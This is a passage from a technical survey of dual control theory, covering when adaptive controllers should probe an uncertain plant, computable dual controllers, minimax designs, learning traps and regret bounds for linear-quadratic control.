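| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

When the final target is 100, the last input has to be several hundred units, so an error in the estimated gain causes a very large miss. Using the nine earlier steps to learn the gain therefore helps a lot. When the final target is zero, learning the gain early has almost no benefit, and the cautious passive method does slightly better.

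In a second experiment, Norman kept the final target at 10 and changed the plant's behavior. When the plant kept its whole position from one step to the next and had a gain of 1, the dual method, which probes, did worse than the cautious passive method. He repeated the test twice to check this, and over all the runs the passive method averaged 15.94 and the dual method 20.54, where lower is better. The difference was about three times its standard error.

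One run shows how this happens. The five early observations gave an estimated gain of 0.157, although the true gain was 1. The cautious passive method applied −0.98 and finished with a cost of 12.4. The dual method applied −8.1 because, under the low estimate, a push would move the plant very little. The plant moved to −8.4, the controller had to bring it back, and the final cost was 47.7. An estimate near zero makes probing look both worthwhile and harmless, but in this run it was not harmless. Raising the final target to 1,000 reversed the result again, with average costs of 2,737 for the dual method and 10,225 for the passive one, though over only 20 runs.

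The dual and passive methods performed about equally (292 against 289) on an unstable plant that doubled its position at each step and had a gain of 2. Norman argues that probing matters less in such a plant because the plant produces informative data without it, and because the plant multiplies the displacement a probe causes, which makes the damage last.

### Economic models

The two economic models in Bar-Shalom's 1981 paper both describe the United States economy, with government spending as the input and a horizon of seven quarters. The first, which Kendrick estimated, follows national product, investment and consumption and has five unknown coefficients. Caution accounted for most of its expected cost, and the probing part was negligible. The second, by Wall, used the same data with different assumptions and a more elaborate estimation method. It had eleven states and three unknown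 coefficients. Its cost was almost entirely deterministic, so the best first input was close to the certainty-equivalent one.

Active learning therefore offered little benefit in either model. But both results are for the first decision, as computed by the approximate method, and neither comes from a simulated comparison of controllers. They also depend on how the economist built the model, since the same data led to one very uncertain model and one fairly certain one.

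Simulated comparisons in economics met the same difficulty as Norman's. Tucci, Kendrick and Amman (2010), in *The parameter set in an adaptive control Monte Carlo experiment*, studied simple tracking models with one state and one input, in which a substantial number of runs can end with extreme costs. They traced these runs to weights that put little or no penalty on the input and to initial estimates of the gain that happened to fall near zero. This helps to explain why both certainty equivalence and dual methods do poorly in some comparisons against a method of intermediate sophistication, which they call expected optimal feedback. An average over such runs reflects the range of starting estimates as much as the controllers, so Norman's repeated runs and his example of a single failure are more useful than a ranking by average cost alone.

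Approximation does not always lead to poor results. *How Active is Active Learning* (2020) reports that an approximate method came close to the dynamic programming solution on a model that Beck and Wieland published in 2002. *Learning and Active Control of Stationary* (2011) compared the optimal policy with simpler rules, including myopic, certainty-equivalent and limited-lookahead ones, and concluded that a simple rule performs well only if it experiments about as much as the optimal policy. By that standard, the three-part method failed in Case VII because it experimented too little, and Norman's method failed in its worst runs because it experimented too much.

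## Dual controllers that can be computed

A designer who cannot solve the Bellman equation for a plant can still build a controller that probes, using either an implicit or an explicit method. An implicit method approximates the equation. Its forecast of future costs is lower when the controller will have learned more about the plant, so the calculation produces some probing without a separate learning goal. Bar-Shalom and Tse's three-part method works this way. An explicit method starts from a controller that would not probe, such as the cautious rule, and adds a test signal, a cap on the remaining uncertainty, or a reward for information.

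The names follow Filatov and Unbehauen's 2000 survey. That survey, Wittenmark's 1995 overview and Mesbah's 2018 survey of predictive control are the usual guides to the field. Engineers use the labels loosely. Klenske and Hennig observe that "dual control" now means both Feldbaum's optimal scheme and methods that only approximate it. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) calls its controllers implicit because they are suboptimal solutions to dual control problems.

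### What each kind must be told

According to Paulen and Fikar (2019), in *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty*, explicit methods need less computing than implicit ones, but only explicit methods require the designer to decide in advance how much performance to give up for excitation.

The running example shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose the controller minimizes the expected next cost plus a charge for the uncertainty that remains:

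(x + b̂u)² + Pu² + σ² + λ·P(next).

The designer picks the weight λ. The table compares the inputs from three values of λ with the best inputs for runs of different lengths, for estimates of 0.5 and zero, with x = P = σ² = 1.

| Steps left | Best input, b̂ = 0.5 | Best input, b̂ = 0 | Weight λ | Input with that weight, b̂ = 0.5 | Input with that weight, b̂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
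| 2 | −0.67 | ±0.43 | 1 | −0.66 | 0 |
| Many | −1.5 | about ±1.4 | 10 | −1.5 | ±1.5 |

A weight of 10 works well over a long run, but on the last step it would still push by 1.5, raising the expected cost from 1.8 to 3.3. A weight of 1 gives nearly the best first input for a two-step run when the estimate is 0.5, but it leaves the controller turned off when the estimate is zero. In that case, the best two-step controller would push by 0.43 in either direction, lowering the expected total cost from 5.00 to 4.87.

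An implicit method computes the value of information at each step, but the designer must supply the length of the run, the penalties at every step and a starting belief. It goes wrong when its approximation of the future is inaccurate, as happened with the three-part method when only the final position counted.

### An implicit controller for nonlinear plants

Klenske and Hennig extended Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation to plants whose response varies with position in an unknown way. They write the unknown response as a weighted sum of fixed curves, or as a small neural network, and represent the controller's belief about the weights by a normal distribution. The controller evaluates each trial input much as the three-part method does, along a predicted path and with a penalty for the remaining uncertainty. For a nonlinear plant, it needs a separate numerical search to find that path. To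 forecast the uncertainty, it runs a Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator for linear plants, along a linearized version of the path, assuming that every measurement matches its prediction. The estimates therefore stay the same, and the variances change by an amount that depends on the trial input.

The search over trial inputs takes most of the computing time because each input requires a new path and a new pass of the filter.

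Klenske and Hennig compared this controller with three others in four small simulated experiments. One knew the true model, and one was certainty-equivalent. The third, an explicit method, added an exploration bonus to certainty equivalence in the form of a fixed-weight penalty on the total predicted variance of the parameters. Each controller ran 50 times in each experiment, with the same random numbers for all four.

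| Average cost (standard deviation) | Model known | Certainty equivalence | Exploration bonus | Dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, two steps | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.84 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.43) |
| Cart with a penalty-free period | 1.75 (0.33) | 2.49 (0.74) | 2.64 (0.37) | 1.96 (0.34) |
| Cart with one irrelevant parameter | 7.15 (3.85) | 15.72 (5.20) | 20.88 (6.74) | 14.33 (5.40) |
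| Cart with parameters assumed to drift | 0.66 (0.51) | 1.76 (0.90) | 84.91 (6.77) | 1.62 (0.56) |

The controllers differ most clearly in the second experiment. A cart on a sloping rail must stay still at first, then has a few steps in which its position is not penalized, and then must move to one side and the other with high precision. The certainty-equivalent controller had little reason to move early on, so it reached the high-precision phase with a poor model. The bonus controller explored from the start, when moving was heavily penalized. The dual controller waited for the unpenalized steps and explored vigorously then.

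In the third experiment the cart's route crosses only one of two unknown slopes. The dual method learned only that slope, while the bonus controller sometimes put effort into learning the other. In the fourth, the controllers modeled the parameters as drifting, so uncertainty about them kept growing. The bonus controller kept disturbing the cart to reduce this uncertainty, even for a part of the rail that the cart had already left, and its loss was about fifty times that of the dual method. A smaller weight on the bonus would probably have done less harm.

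The lead over certainty equivalence is less secure. If we treat the runs as independent, the gap is more than four times its standard error in the second experiment, but only about half to 1.3 standard errors in the other three. The shared random numbers might make those three gaps more reliable than this suggests, but Klenske and Hennig do not report the run-by-run differences needed to check. They call all four systems very simple and use them mainly to show how the controllers' behavior differs.

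*Probabilistic control*, a project page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a simulated application to buildings, in which the controller learns how a building behaves while heating or cooling it in response to electricity prices and the weather.

### Predictive control with an information term

Most explicit designs for larger plants build on predictive control. A predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs over a window of fixed length, applies the first, then moves the window forward one step and plans again after the next measurement. The designer makes it dual by adding a term to the planned cost for the information that the plan will yield. In the running example, the variance after two planned inputs u₀ and u₁ is 1/(1 + u₀² + u₁²), so the controller could minimize the expected cost of both steps plus λ times that variance. It updates b̂ and P after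 each measurement, before planning again.

Such a controller can plan further ahead than the bonus in Klenske and Hennig's experiments, which covered only the steps the current input needed to affect the belief. If its window includes the penalty-free period, it can take into account that a later push will give the same information for a smaller penalty. A longer window does not help it distinguish useful information from useless information, so the designer still has to weight each parameter's uncertainty by its effect on the cost, as several explicit methods now do. The added term also makes the optimization harder, because the total cost can have a local minimum on each side of zero, and a solver that starts on the wrong side may stop there.

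Paulen and Fikar avoid the weight by building the learning into the plan. In their simulated filtration process, the controller sets the flow of fresh water into a tank, relative to the outflow through a membrane, to reach given concentrations as quickly as possible. The controller is given only an interval for each parameter. It plans over a branching tree. Each branch assumes different parameter values and narrows the intervals as the measurements on that branch would. An early input that makes the measurements differ between branches allows a better-suited input on each branch afterwards, so the plan can include excitation without a reward for it.

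The tree grows quickly, so the designer lets it branch for only a few steps, after which the controller follows a formula for the optimal input. Experience with similar controllers suggests that one or two steps of branching are usually enough. Paulen and Fikar assume that the controller measures or accurately estimates every state and that the model has the right structure. The structure matters because a tree of parameter values cannot represent an effect that the model omits.

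### Exploring first

A designer can also separate learning and control in time, by first exciting the plant, then estimating a model from the data and controlling with that model. Iannelli, Khosravi and Smith (2020), in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem*, tried this on two randomly generated stable plants over 100 steps. They applied random inputs until a switching time, then used the best controller for the estimated model. A later switch gave a better model but left less time to use it. The best switching time depended on the true plant, which a designer does not know beforehand.

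They then replaced the two phases with a single rule that changes over time and minimizes the worst cost over a set of plausible plants. If the design holds that set fixed, excitation only adds to the cost, so the best amount is zero. If the design accounts for the set shrinking as data arrive, excitation can reduce the worst cost by more than it adds. On a plant with three states, the resulting controller explored for roughly the first 20 steps, almost entirely by changing its feedback so that its ordinary responses to the state became more informative. It added practically no random signal. Like the three-part method, the design simplifies the problem by shrinking the set around the initial estimate without accounting for changes in that estimate.

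*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) calls this selectivity "targeted exploration". The controller is designed to reduce uncertainty in the parameters that matter most for control, especially where that uncertainty prevents a certainty-equivalent controller from stabilizing every plausible plant.

The form of the test signal matters as well as its size. In *Sequential learning and control* (2023), Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues explore with a sum of sine waves at chosen frequencies. An optimizer finds the amplitudes that guarantee a required amount of information with the least energy. The same calculation designs the later feedback as a function of the estimate that exploration will produce, so the controller doesn't have to be redesigned after the data are collected.

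In a test on a chain of four states, where the input enters at one end and the state at the other end is hard to excite, random inputs gave about a tenth as much information about that last state as the designed signals did with the same energy. Most of the difference arises because the chain weakens inputs that change quickly. At each step, a state keeps 0.49 of its own value and receives 0.49 of the value of the state before it. A steady input therefore reaches the far end at about 85 per cent of its size, while an input that alternates in sign at every step reaches it at about 1 per cent. A random input spreads its energy over all frequencies, so over a long run it delivers roughly a ninth of the energy to the far end that a steady input would. The design uses ten frequencies because a steady input alone could not identify every parameter.

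The guarantees were more modest. On a measure of steady-state error (lower is better), a controller that knew the plant scored 2.65, and a robust controller that used only the initial knowledge scored 3.05. The method could guarantee no better than about 2.85 in advance, however much energy went into exploration. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a conservative step in the feedback design. They assume a stable plant with exactly measured states, and their uncertainty bounds hold strictly only for very long experiments, while the simulated one lasted 100 steps. Exploring an unstable plant, or one with limits it must not cross, requires further safeguards.

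### Planning for the worst case

All these designs need either a starting belief or a set of plausible plants around an initial estimate. In *Dual Control*, Rantzer drops probabilities altogether because the dynamic programming is prohibitively complex and its results are fragile when the model has the wrong structure. He uses minimax designs, which prepare the controller for the worst disturbances and parameters an opponent could pick. The designer looks for the smallest γ for which the total squared error never exceeds γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting position.

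*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* solves this problem exactly when the controller can push every state directly. With one state, the plant is x(next) = a·x + b·u + w, where w is the disturbance, a is either α or −α, and b is either 1 or −1. The controller knows α but neither sign. The smallest achievable γ is

α + √(1 + α²).

For α = 1.1 this is about 2.59, compared with 1 if the controller knew both signs. In terms of squares, not knowing them raises the guaranteed bound from 1 to about 6.7 times the squared disturbance.

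The optimal controller scores each combination of signs by how well it fits the past data. If the best score reaches a threshold that grows with the square of the distance from the target, the controller treats that combination as true and applies the certainty-equivalent input. Below the threshold, it randomizes its input. With no data, it can choose α·x or −α·x with equal probability. One input cancels the plant's own movement and the other doubles it, so the expected square of the next position, before the disturbance, is 2α²x². When the best score is halfway to the threshold, the controller chooses the likelier direction with probability 3/4.

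Randomizing the probe's direction helps here because the opponent can anticipate any fixed choice and pick the gain's sign to make it fail, which it can't do if the direction is decided by a coin toss. Under a prior, randomizing didn't help, because to a controller unsure of the sign, both directions were equally good in expectation.

In simulations with 10 and 100 states, the plant began to track a moving reference after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps, respectively, when the controller had enough data to estimate the plant in every direction. The theorem requires that the states are measured exactly, the input is not penalized, the input matrix is known except for its sign, and the dynamics without input stretch every state by the same factor. Rantzer notes in the proof that two of its inequalities need further elaboration.

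*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) relaxes the condition on the input. The plant can have several states but only one input. How the states evolve without input is known, but the vector of input effects is known only to lie within certain bounds, and its sign is unknown. Unless the plant needs no control, the possible vectors form two groups, each containing the reverses of the vectors in the other.

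At each step the controller computes the vector of effects that would most degrade its performance, given the data so far. If that vector lies inside one group, the data have determined the direction well enough, and the controller acts as if the vector were true. If it is a blend of vectors from both groups, the direction is still uncertain, and the controller randomizes its input.

His example has two states. Without control, one combination of them grows by 10 per cent at each step and another halves. The true input effects are 1.2 on the first state and −0.6 on the second, so the input pushes exactly along the growing direction. The simulated plant starts close to the shrinking direction, and the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring is not worthwhile there. At the fourth step it randomizes its input once, quickly learns the input effects, and can then control the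 growth.

The guarantee for this example is loose. The cost counts a tenth of the squared state plus a small penalty on the input, and γ is 10, so the theorem allows the total squared state to reach 1,000 times the total squared disturbance. The 2026 result comes from solving an inequality instead of the Bellman equation, so it proves that the controller meets its bound but not that the controller is optimal. Rantzer assumes that the controller measures the states exactly and that suitable inputs could limit the sum of their squares. As next steps, he lists plants whose own dynamics are also unknown, plants with several inputs, and plants that need a different measure of size.

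A controller can be optimal in the worst case without probing. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies x(next) = a·x + u + w, where the input's effect is known, each disturbance is at most 1 in size, and a lies between −Δ and Δ. The aim is to keep the peak size of x as small as possible. Ho proves that no controller can guarantee a peak below 1 + Δ. One controller that achieves this value never probes. It tracks the interval of values of a that fit the data and acts as if a were the midpoint.

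If Δ = 3 and the plant starts at its target, the first disturbance can move it to 1 without revealing anything about a. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller applies no input, and the plant can reach 3 + 1 = 4. That position is possible only if a is 3, so the controller can then determine a exactly. If the controller had begun with a probe of 0.5, the plant could have reached 1.5 and then 5.5, because the plant multiplies the probe by a before the controller can use the resulting measurement.

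The two results differ because their unknowns and criteria differ. In Ho's problem, any movement away from the target gives evidence about a, whether or not the controller acts. Rantzer assumes known dynamics partly because an input's effect, unlike the plant's own dynamics, can be learned only by using the input. Rantzer also adds up the error over the whole run, so smaller errors later can make up for a brief excursion, which is not possible under a limit on the peak.

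### A gain that changes sign in a paper mill

The best-known industrial case of a gain with an unknown sign comes from papermaking. A wood-chip refiner grinds chips into pulp between two ridged plates, at least one of which turns. The controller adjusts the gap between the plates to keep the motor load steady. Normally a narrower gap raises the load, but if the gap becomes too small, the pad of pulp between the plates collapses, and a narrower gap then lowers the load. If the load is then too low, an ordinary controller closes the gap further, which lowers the load again and can drive the plates into each other. The plates also wear, so the gain drifts even while its sign stays the same.

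The running example shows how fast this can go wrong. Let x be the load's distance from its target, and suppose the controller is fairly sure of the normal gain, with b̂ = −1 and P = 0.05, when the pad collapses and the true gain becomes 1. The load is one unit below its target and σ² is 1. If the actual noise is zero at every step, the cautious rule takes the load to about 2, 4 and then 10 units below target before the estimate changes sign. The new estimate, 0.34, is too small, so the next correction overshoots to about 16 units above the target.

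A controller that allowed for sudden changes would keep P larger and detect them sooner, but the larger P would make the cautious rule prone to turn-off, especially near the load peak between the two regimes, where the gain is zero. Small deliberate movements of the gap keep the estimate current there. Dumont and Åström wrote about controlling these machines in 1988, and Allison and colleagues published a dual adaptive controller for the motor load in 1995.

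### Self-optimizing control

In the refiner, trouble starts at the peak of the load curve. In other plants the unknown peak is the target, as it was for the automatic optimizers that Feldbaum's laboratory built. A car's most economical cruising speed, for example, changes with the slope and surface of the road, and the controller is not given that speed in advance. Much of the recent work is called dual control for exploration and exploitation, and it began with search robots. *Perspective view of autonomous control in unknown environment* (2022) illustrates the approach with a robot looking for a source.

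Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, apply it to the cruising problem. Their controller keeps several estimates of how the car's performance depends on its speed, each with its own best speed. For every candidate input, it predicts the next speed and how each estimate would change. It then chooses the input that minimizes the squared distance between the predicted speed and the average of the best speeds, plus the spread of those best speeds.

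Dong and colleagues derive both terms from a single objective, the expected squared distance between the next speed and the true best speed, so the designer does not have to choose a weight between them. But a measurement that arrives after the car reaches its next speed cannot bring that speed closer to the best one. The measurement lowers the variance of the best speed but also moves the estimate, and on average the two effects cancel, as they did for m² + P. The spread term encourages exploration only because the controller assumes the next measurement will match its average prediction, and so ignores the movement of the estimate.

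The method therefore amounts to an information reward with a weight of 1. That weight is sensible if the controller has one more step to use what it learns, because the expected cost of that step would include exactly the remaining variance. For a longer run, it is probably too small. *k-Step Look-Ahead Active Concurrent Learning-Based Dual Control of Exploration and Exploitation* extends the approach to plans several steps long.

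The method's main advance is speed. Because the objective is a sum of squares, a solver can replace the hard problem with a series of simple least-squares problems. Dong and colleagues report that this is about ten times faster than a general-purpose solver. In a hardware test with a simulated car, the longest calculation took 83 microseconds on a processor of the kind used in cars. In simulation, the controller also tracked the best speed more closely than an earlier dual method and extremum seeking, a standard technique for finding a peak from measured performance.

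## Whether a controller learns enough in the long run

A plant that runs for months or years produces a measurement at every step, whether or not its controller probes. A controller that keeps re-estimating the plant from these measurements and acting on its estimates often finds the true parameters in the end. But a wrong model can correctly predict everything that happens under the controller's own inputs, and then more data of the same kind will not correct it.

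### Models that the controller's own inputs confirm

The running example has one unknown, the gain b. Suppose instead that the plant keeps an unknown share a of its position at each step, so that x(next) = a·x + b·u + e, with both a and b unknown. Under any fixed rule u = −K·x, the plant follows

x(next) = (a − bK)·x + e.

However long the run, the measurements can determine only a − bK, not a and b separately. If (a, b) is the true pair, then (a + KΔ, b + Δ) fits the data equally well for any Δ, because the two changes cancel in a − bK.

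Data from a second rule with a different K would reveal a second combination of a and b, and the two combinations determine both values. A controller that updates its estimates also changes its rule, so it often learns both values. It gets stuck with a wrong model when the rule it computes from that model is the same rule that produced the data.

Such self-confirming models are easy to construct. Suppose a and b are both 1, the noise variance is 1, and each step costs x² + u². Suppose also that the controller has come to estimate a as 0.75 and b as 0.25.

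| | True plant | Controller's model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of position kept, a | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gain, b | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best rule | u = −0.62x | u = −0.33x |
| Share kept under u = −0.33x | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average cost per step under u = −0.33x | 2 | 2 |

The controller's model predicts a cost of 2 per step, and the actual cost is 2, so its data give no sign that a better rule would lower the cost to 1.62. A single input that departs from the rule would give evidence of the mistake, because an extra push of −1 moves the true plant by one unit, while the model predicts a quarter of a unit.

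The mistake matters here because the cost includes a penalty on the input. Without that penalty, the controller would use K = â/b̂ to cancel the position completely, so its estimates would imply that a − bK is zero. The data match the estimates only if a − bK really is zero, and K is then the best rule even if both estimates are wrong.

Borkar and Varaiya studied the general problem in 1979 for plants that move among separate states with probabilities that depend on an unknown parameter. According to *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, they derived conditions under which the data identify the parameter and showed that an adaptive controller may not find it.

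### The dispute over repeated least squares

Economists encountered a similar problem in a simpler plant with no position, y = c + b·u + e, where c and b are both unknown and the aim is to keep the output y at a target. The controller again uses certainty equivalence. After each measurement, it fits a straight line to all the data by least squares and applies the input at which the line reaches the target.

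Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated such a rule in a linear model with two unknown parameters. In the simulations, the rule converged to the correct one as efficiently as any alternative that reliably converges. A linear combination of the parameter estimates converged, but the simulations did not confirm that each estimate did. If the individual estimates converged, they did so slowly, at a rate of about 1/log t, where t is the number of steps.

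A rough calculation shows why the rate is so slow. As the controller improves, its inputs cluster around the correct one, which gives a good estimate of the line's height there but a poor estimate of its slope, b. The error in the input after t steps is about σ/(b√t), so the squared errors add up to about (σ²/b²)·log t. The controller can estimate b only from this variation in its inputs, so the variance of its estimate is about b²/log t. After a million steps, log t is only about 14, and the standard deviation of the estimate is still about 27 per cent of b.

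Taylor and Anderson's conjecture that the method always works is false. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, gave a counterexample in which the inputs can get stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose c = 0 and b = 1, the target is 1, and inputs are limited to between 0.5 and 1.5. The first input is 0.5, and a large disturbance raises the output to 2. The second input is 1.5, and the output is 1.5. The fitted line now slopes downward and reaches the target at an input of 2.5, so the controller applies the largest permitted input, 1.5. Outputs at that input have an expected value of 1.5, and while the controller stays there, the fitted line passes through their running average and the first point. The controller leaves the edge only if the running average rises above 2, which makes the line slope upward, or falls below 1. The average fluctuates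 less as outputs accumulate, so there is a positive chance that neither ever happens.

The counterexample disproves a claim of certainty but does not show that failure is common. Simulations can easily miss a failure that requires an unlucky start and a narrow range of inputs.

*On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* found that the trap does not depend on limits to the input. In its main example, the output is θ·u plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5 and the first input is 1. After that, the controller sets each input to its least-squares estimate of θ, minus 1. If the estimate ever equals 1, the input is zero, the next measurement gives no information about θ, and the estimate never moves again. The estimate can also get stuck near 1, because the closer it comes, the smaller the inputs are and the less each new measurement can move it. In 2,000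 simulated runs of 10,000 steps, about 20 per cent settled at 1, and they were still there when the runs were extended to 30,000 steps.

The paper proves that only two outcomes are possible when θ is constant. Either the squares of the inputs add up to infinity and the estimate converges to the truth, or they add up to a finite number and the estimate converges to 1. If the controller knows enough to rule out 1, the estimate at which its input is zero, it always learns θ. A changing θ does not necessarily help. In simulations where θ repeatedly rose slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fell back, the estimate still settled at 1 in 20 per cent of runs.

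One remedy is for the controller to fit its estimate only to a well-chosen window of recent measurements. Small inputs then make the estimate very noisy, and the noise moves it out of the trap. This avoids deliberate probing but discards older data. The integrator in the running example can escape without discarding data, because disturbances move its position and so enlarge its inputs. This plant has no position, so disturbances cannot enlarge its inputs in this way.

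### Why an optimal learner may stop

These failures occur in controllers that ignore the value of information. A controller that accounts for it perfectly can also stop learning before it knows the true system, if it discounts the future.

The controller's beliefs must settle whether or not it learns the parameter. A new measurement does not change the expected value of m² + P, so the variance P falls on average by the variance of the resulting movement in the estimate m. The variances of all future movements therefore cannot add up to more than the current P, and the movements shrink toward zero. This may happen because the controller has learned the parameter, or because its chosen inputs no longer distinguish between the values it still considers possible.

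Rothschild raised the question for bandits in 1974. He found that a gambler who plays optimally but values later winnings less than present ones may never identify the best machine. McLennan in 1984, Easley and Kiefer in 1988, and other economists extended the question to other problems of learning by acting. Kiefer and Nyarko's theory for the linear plant y = b·u + e, on which Wang and colleagues built, is part of this work.

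A simple case shows exactly when learning stops being worthwhile. Let the gain b be +H or −H with equal probability, let the noise have variance 1, and let the loss at each step be (u − b)², so that the ideal input equals the gain. At even odds the best input for the present step is zero, which reveals nothing about b. A probe of size u raises the present loss by u². Its later benefit also grows like u² when u is small. This is because the expected value of m², where m is the mean of b given the observations, rises by at most H⁴u², and by almost exactly that for small u. Whether to probe therefore depends on how much a given value of m² reduces later losses.

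Let that worth be v·m², measured as the total discounted saving compared with never acting. With discount factor α, it satisfies

v·m² = max over u of { 2mu − u² + α·v·(m² + H⁴u²) }.

The best input is u = m/(1 − αvH⁴), and substituting it gives

v·(1 − α)·(1 − αvH⁴) = 1.

As v varies, the left side never exceeds (1 − α)/(4αH⁴), so the equation has a solution only if

H⁴ ≤ (1 − α)/(4α).

Within that limit, no saving is available at even odds and the optimal controller never acts, but a small enough probe is always worthwhile beyond it.

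| Discount factor α | Largest H for which the controller never learns |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.13 |

A controller that initially leans slightly toward one sign can lose that lean. For H = 0.4 and α = 0.9, the best input near even odds is about 1.56 times the myopic input m, and a typical measurement then raises or lowers m by 25 per cent. One rise and one fall of that size leave m about 6 per cent smaller. Over many steps these losses compound, and the belief is likely to return to even odds, where the inputs stop.

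Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call this a "stochastic ratchet effect" and prove that it produces learning traps for a broad class of problems with finitely many parameter values and outcomes. If a learner that ignores the future falls into such a trap with positive probability, so does an optimal learner whose discount factor is positive but small enough. They also explain that patience removes the trap because, with a discount factor close to 1, an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake, so the optimal action jumps from one side of zero to the other. A learner that stops experimenting is still acting rationally by its own standards, since it values the knowledge it gives up less than what it would lose by experimenting.

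### Regret and the squared error

Most recent work does not discount the future, and measures a controller by its regret, the extra cost it pays compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. If J* is the average cost per step of the best fixed linear rule for the true plant, then over T steps

regret = (total cost over T steps) − T·J*.

If regret grows in proportion to T, the controller's ignorance of the system keeps hurting its performance however long it runs, whereas if regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step falls to zero.

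How fast the regret grows depends on how much an error in the model raises the cost. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that for linear plants with quadratic costs, the cost of the certainty-equivalent rule exceeds the optimal cost by an amount of the order of the squared parameter error, once the error is small enough. The error is squared because the cost is flat at its minimum, so a small mistake in the rule raises it very little. The result also covers plants with noisy sensors. The table illustrates the result for the plant with a = b = 1, when the controller overestimates a and underestimates b by the same amount.

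| Error in each estimate | Rule K | Extra cost over the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 1.42 | 126% |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 1,030% |
| 0.6 | 2.58 | No limit: the plant is unstable |

When the estimation errors are small, doubling them roughly quadruples the certainty-equivalent controller's extra cost. When they are large, the controller overcorrects so strongly that it destabilizes the plant. Dean and colleagues had designed a robust controller that allows for the size of the uncertainty, and its extra cost is proportional to the error instead of its square. Mania and colleagues point out that the robust controller still works at errors that would make the certainty-equivalent one fail, and performs worse only when the estimates are good.

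### Random noise reaches the best rate

Mania and colleagues also showed that simple exploration then gives a regret of about √T. The controller applies the certainty-equivalent input plus a small random push. If the push has variance s², it adds a cost proportional to s² at each step, or s²T in all. The squared error in the model after T steps is proportional to 1/(s²T), and multiplying by T steps gives a loss proportional to 1/s². The sum

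s²T + 1/s²

is smallest when s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. If the extra cost grew in proportion to the error, as it does in the analysis of the robust controller, the best balance would give T to the power 2/3. Leaving constants aside, that is 10,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that, for almost every plant and any algorithm, there is a nearby plant on which the regret is at least of the order of √T. This means that regret cannot in general grow as slowly as log T, as other researchers had conjectured it could. Regret of log T would be only about 14 after a million steps.

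Their proof uses the self-confirming models described above. If a controller always applies nearly the best rule u = −K·x, it cannot tell (a, b) from (a + KΔ, b + Δ), even though the two plants usually have different best rules. It has to depart from the rule to tell them apart. Let D be the sum of the squared departures. The departures add a loss proportional to D, and the data they produce leave a squared error in Δ of about 1/D, which adds a loss of about T/D over the run. For any method, D + T/D is at least 2√T. Adding random noise already achieves a loss of order √T, so planning can only reduce the constant.

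For plants with several inputs and states, the best achievable regret is of order √(d_u²·d_x·T), where d_u is the number of inputs and d_x the number of states. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by about 1.4. Simchowitz and Foster's controller attains this rate by re-estimating the plant at intervals that double in length and adding less noise in each interval than in the one before. The disturbances already acting on the plant quickly reveal a − bK, so the controller needs to add noise only to learn the combinations of a and b that it cannot learn by following its rule exactly.

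### When the regret is only logarithmic

The controller needs no added noise if it can learn everything that matters from ordinary operation. In the running example, the controller knows that a is 1, so it can work out b from a − bK. Disturbances keep pushing the plant off target, and each correction provides more information about b, so the variance of the estimate falls to about b²/t after t steps. The cost of the certainty-equivalent rule at step t is then about σ²/t higher than that of the ideal rule. Over a run of T steps, the extra cost totals about σ²·log T, once the estimate is close enough to the true gain for these approximations to hold.

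An unknown sideways drift gives the same logarithmic rate, because the inputs don't affect how fast the controller learns it. The least-squares problem with unknown c and b also has this rate when the inputs do not get trapped. The slope of the line stays uncertain for a very long time, but the controller only needs to know the input at which the line reaches the target, and the squared errors in the output add up to σ²·log T. A plant with both a and b unknown, but no penalty on the input, behaves in much the same way, because every model that fits its data leads to the right control rule.

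Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound reflects the same point. It approaches zero as a − bK does, because a − bK, the share of the position that remains under the best rule, determines how much the best rule changes from one confusable plant to the next. They also cite logarithmic regret for a problem in which costs change over time but the plant is known, so the controller has nothing to learn about it.

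### Gains too small to be worth learning

The lower bound uses nearby plants whose distance from the true one is on the order of T^(−1/4), where T is the length of the run. Jia's preprint *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) studies differences of this size and finds the exact point at which learning starts to help.

The plant runs in N separate episodes of unit length, and its position returns to zero before each one. The input has an unknown effect θ, every input carries a quadratic cost, and a further cost depends on the final position. If θ is zero, the best input is zero, which gives no information about θ. Jia assumes only that θ lies within some distance of zero, and looks for the controller with the smallest worst-case regret. When the final cost equals the final position, doing nothing in every episode is the best policy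 if and only if

N·θ⁴ ≤ 1/2

for every possible θ. With 10,000 episodes, a controller that knows θ to lie within 0.084 of zero should not try to learn it. Halving the range that is not worth learning takes 16 times as many episodes. If the input has d components with unknown effects, and the controller still observes only one position, the limit rises from 1/2 to d²/2.

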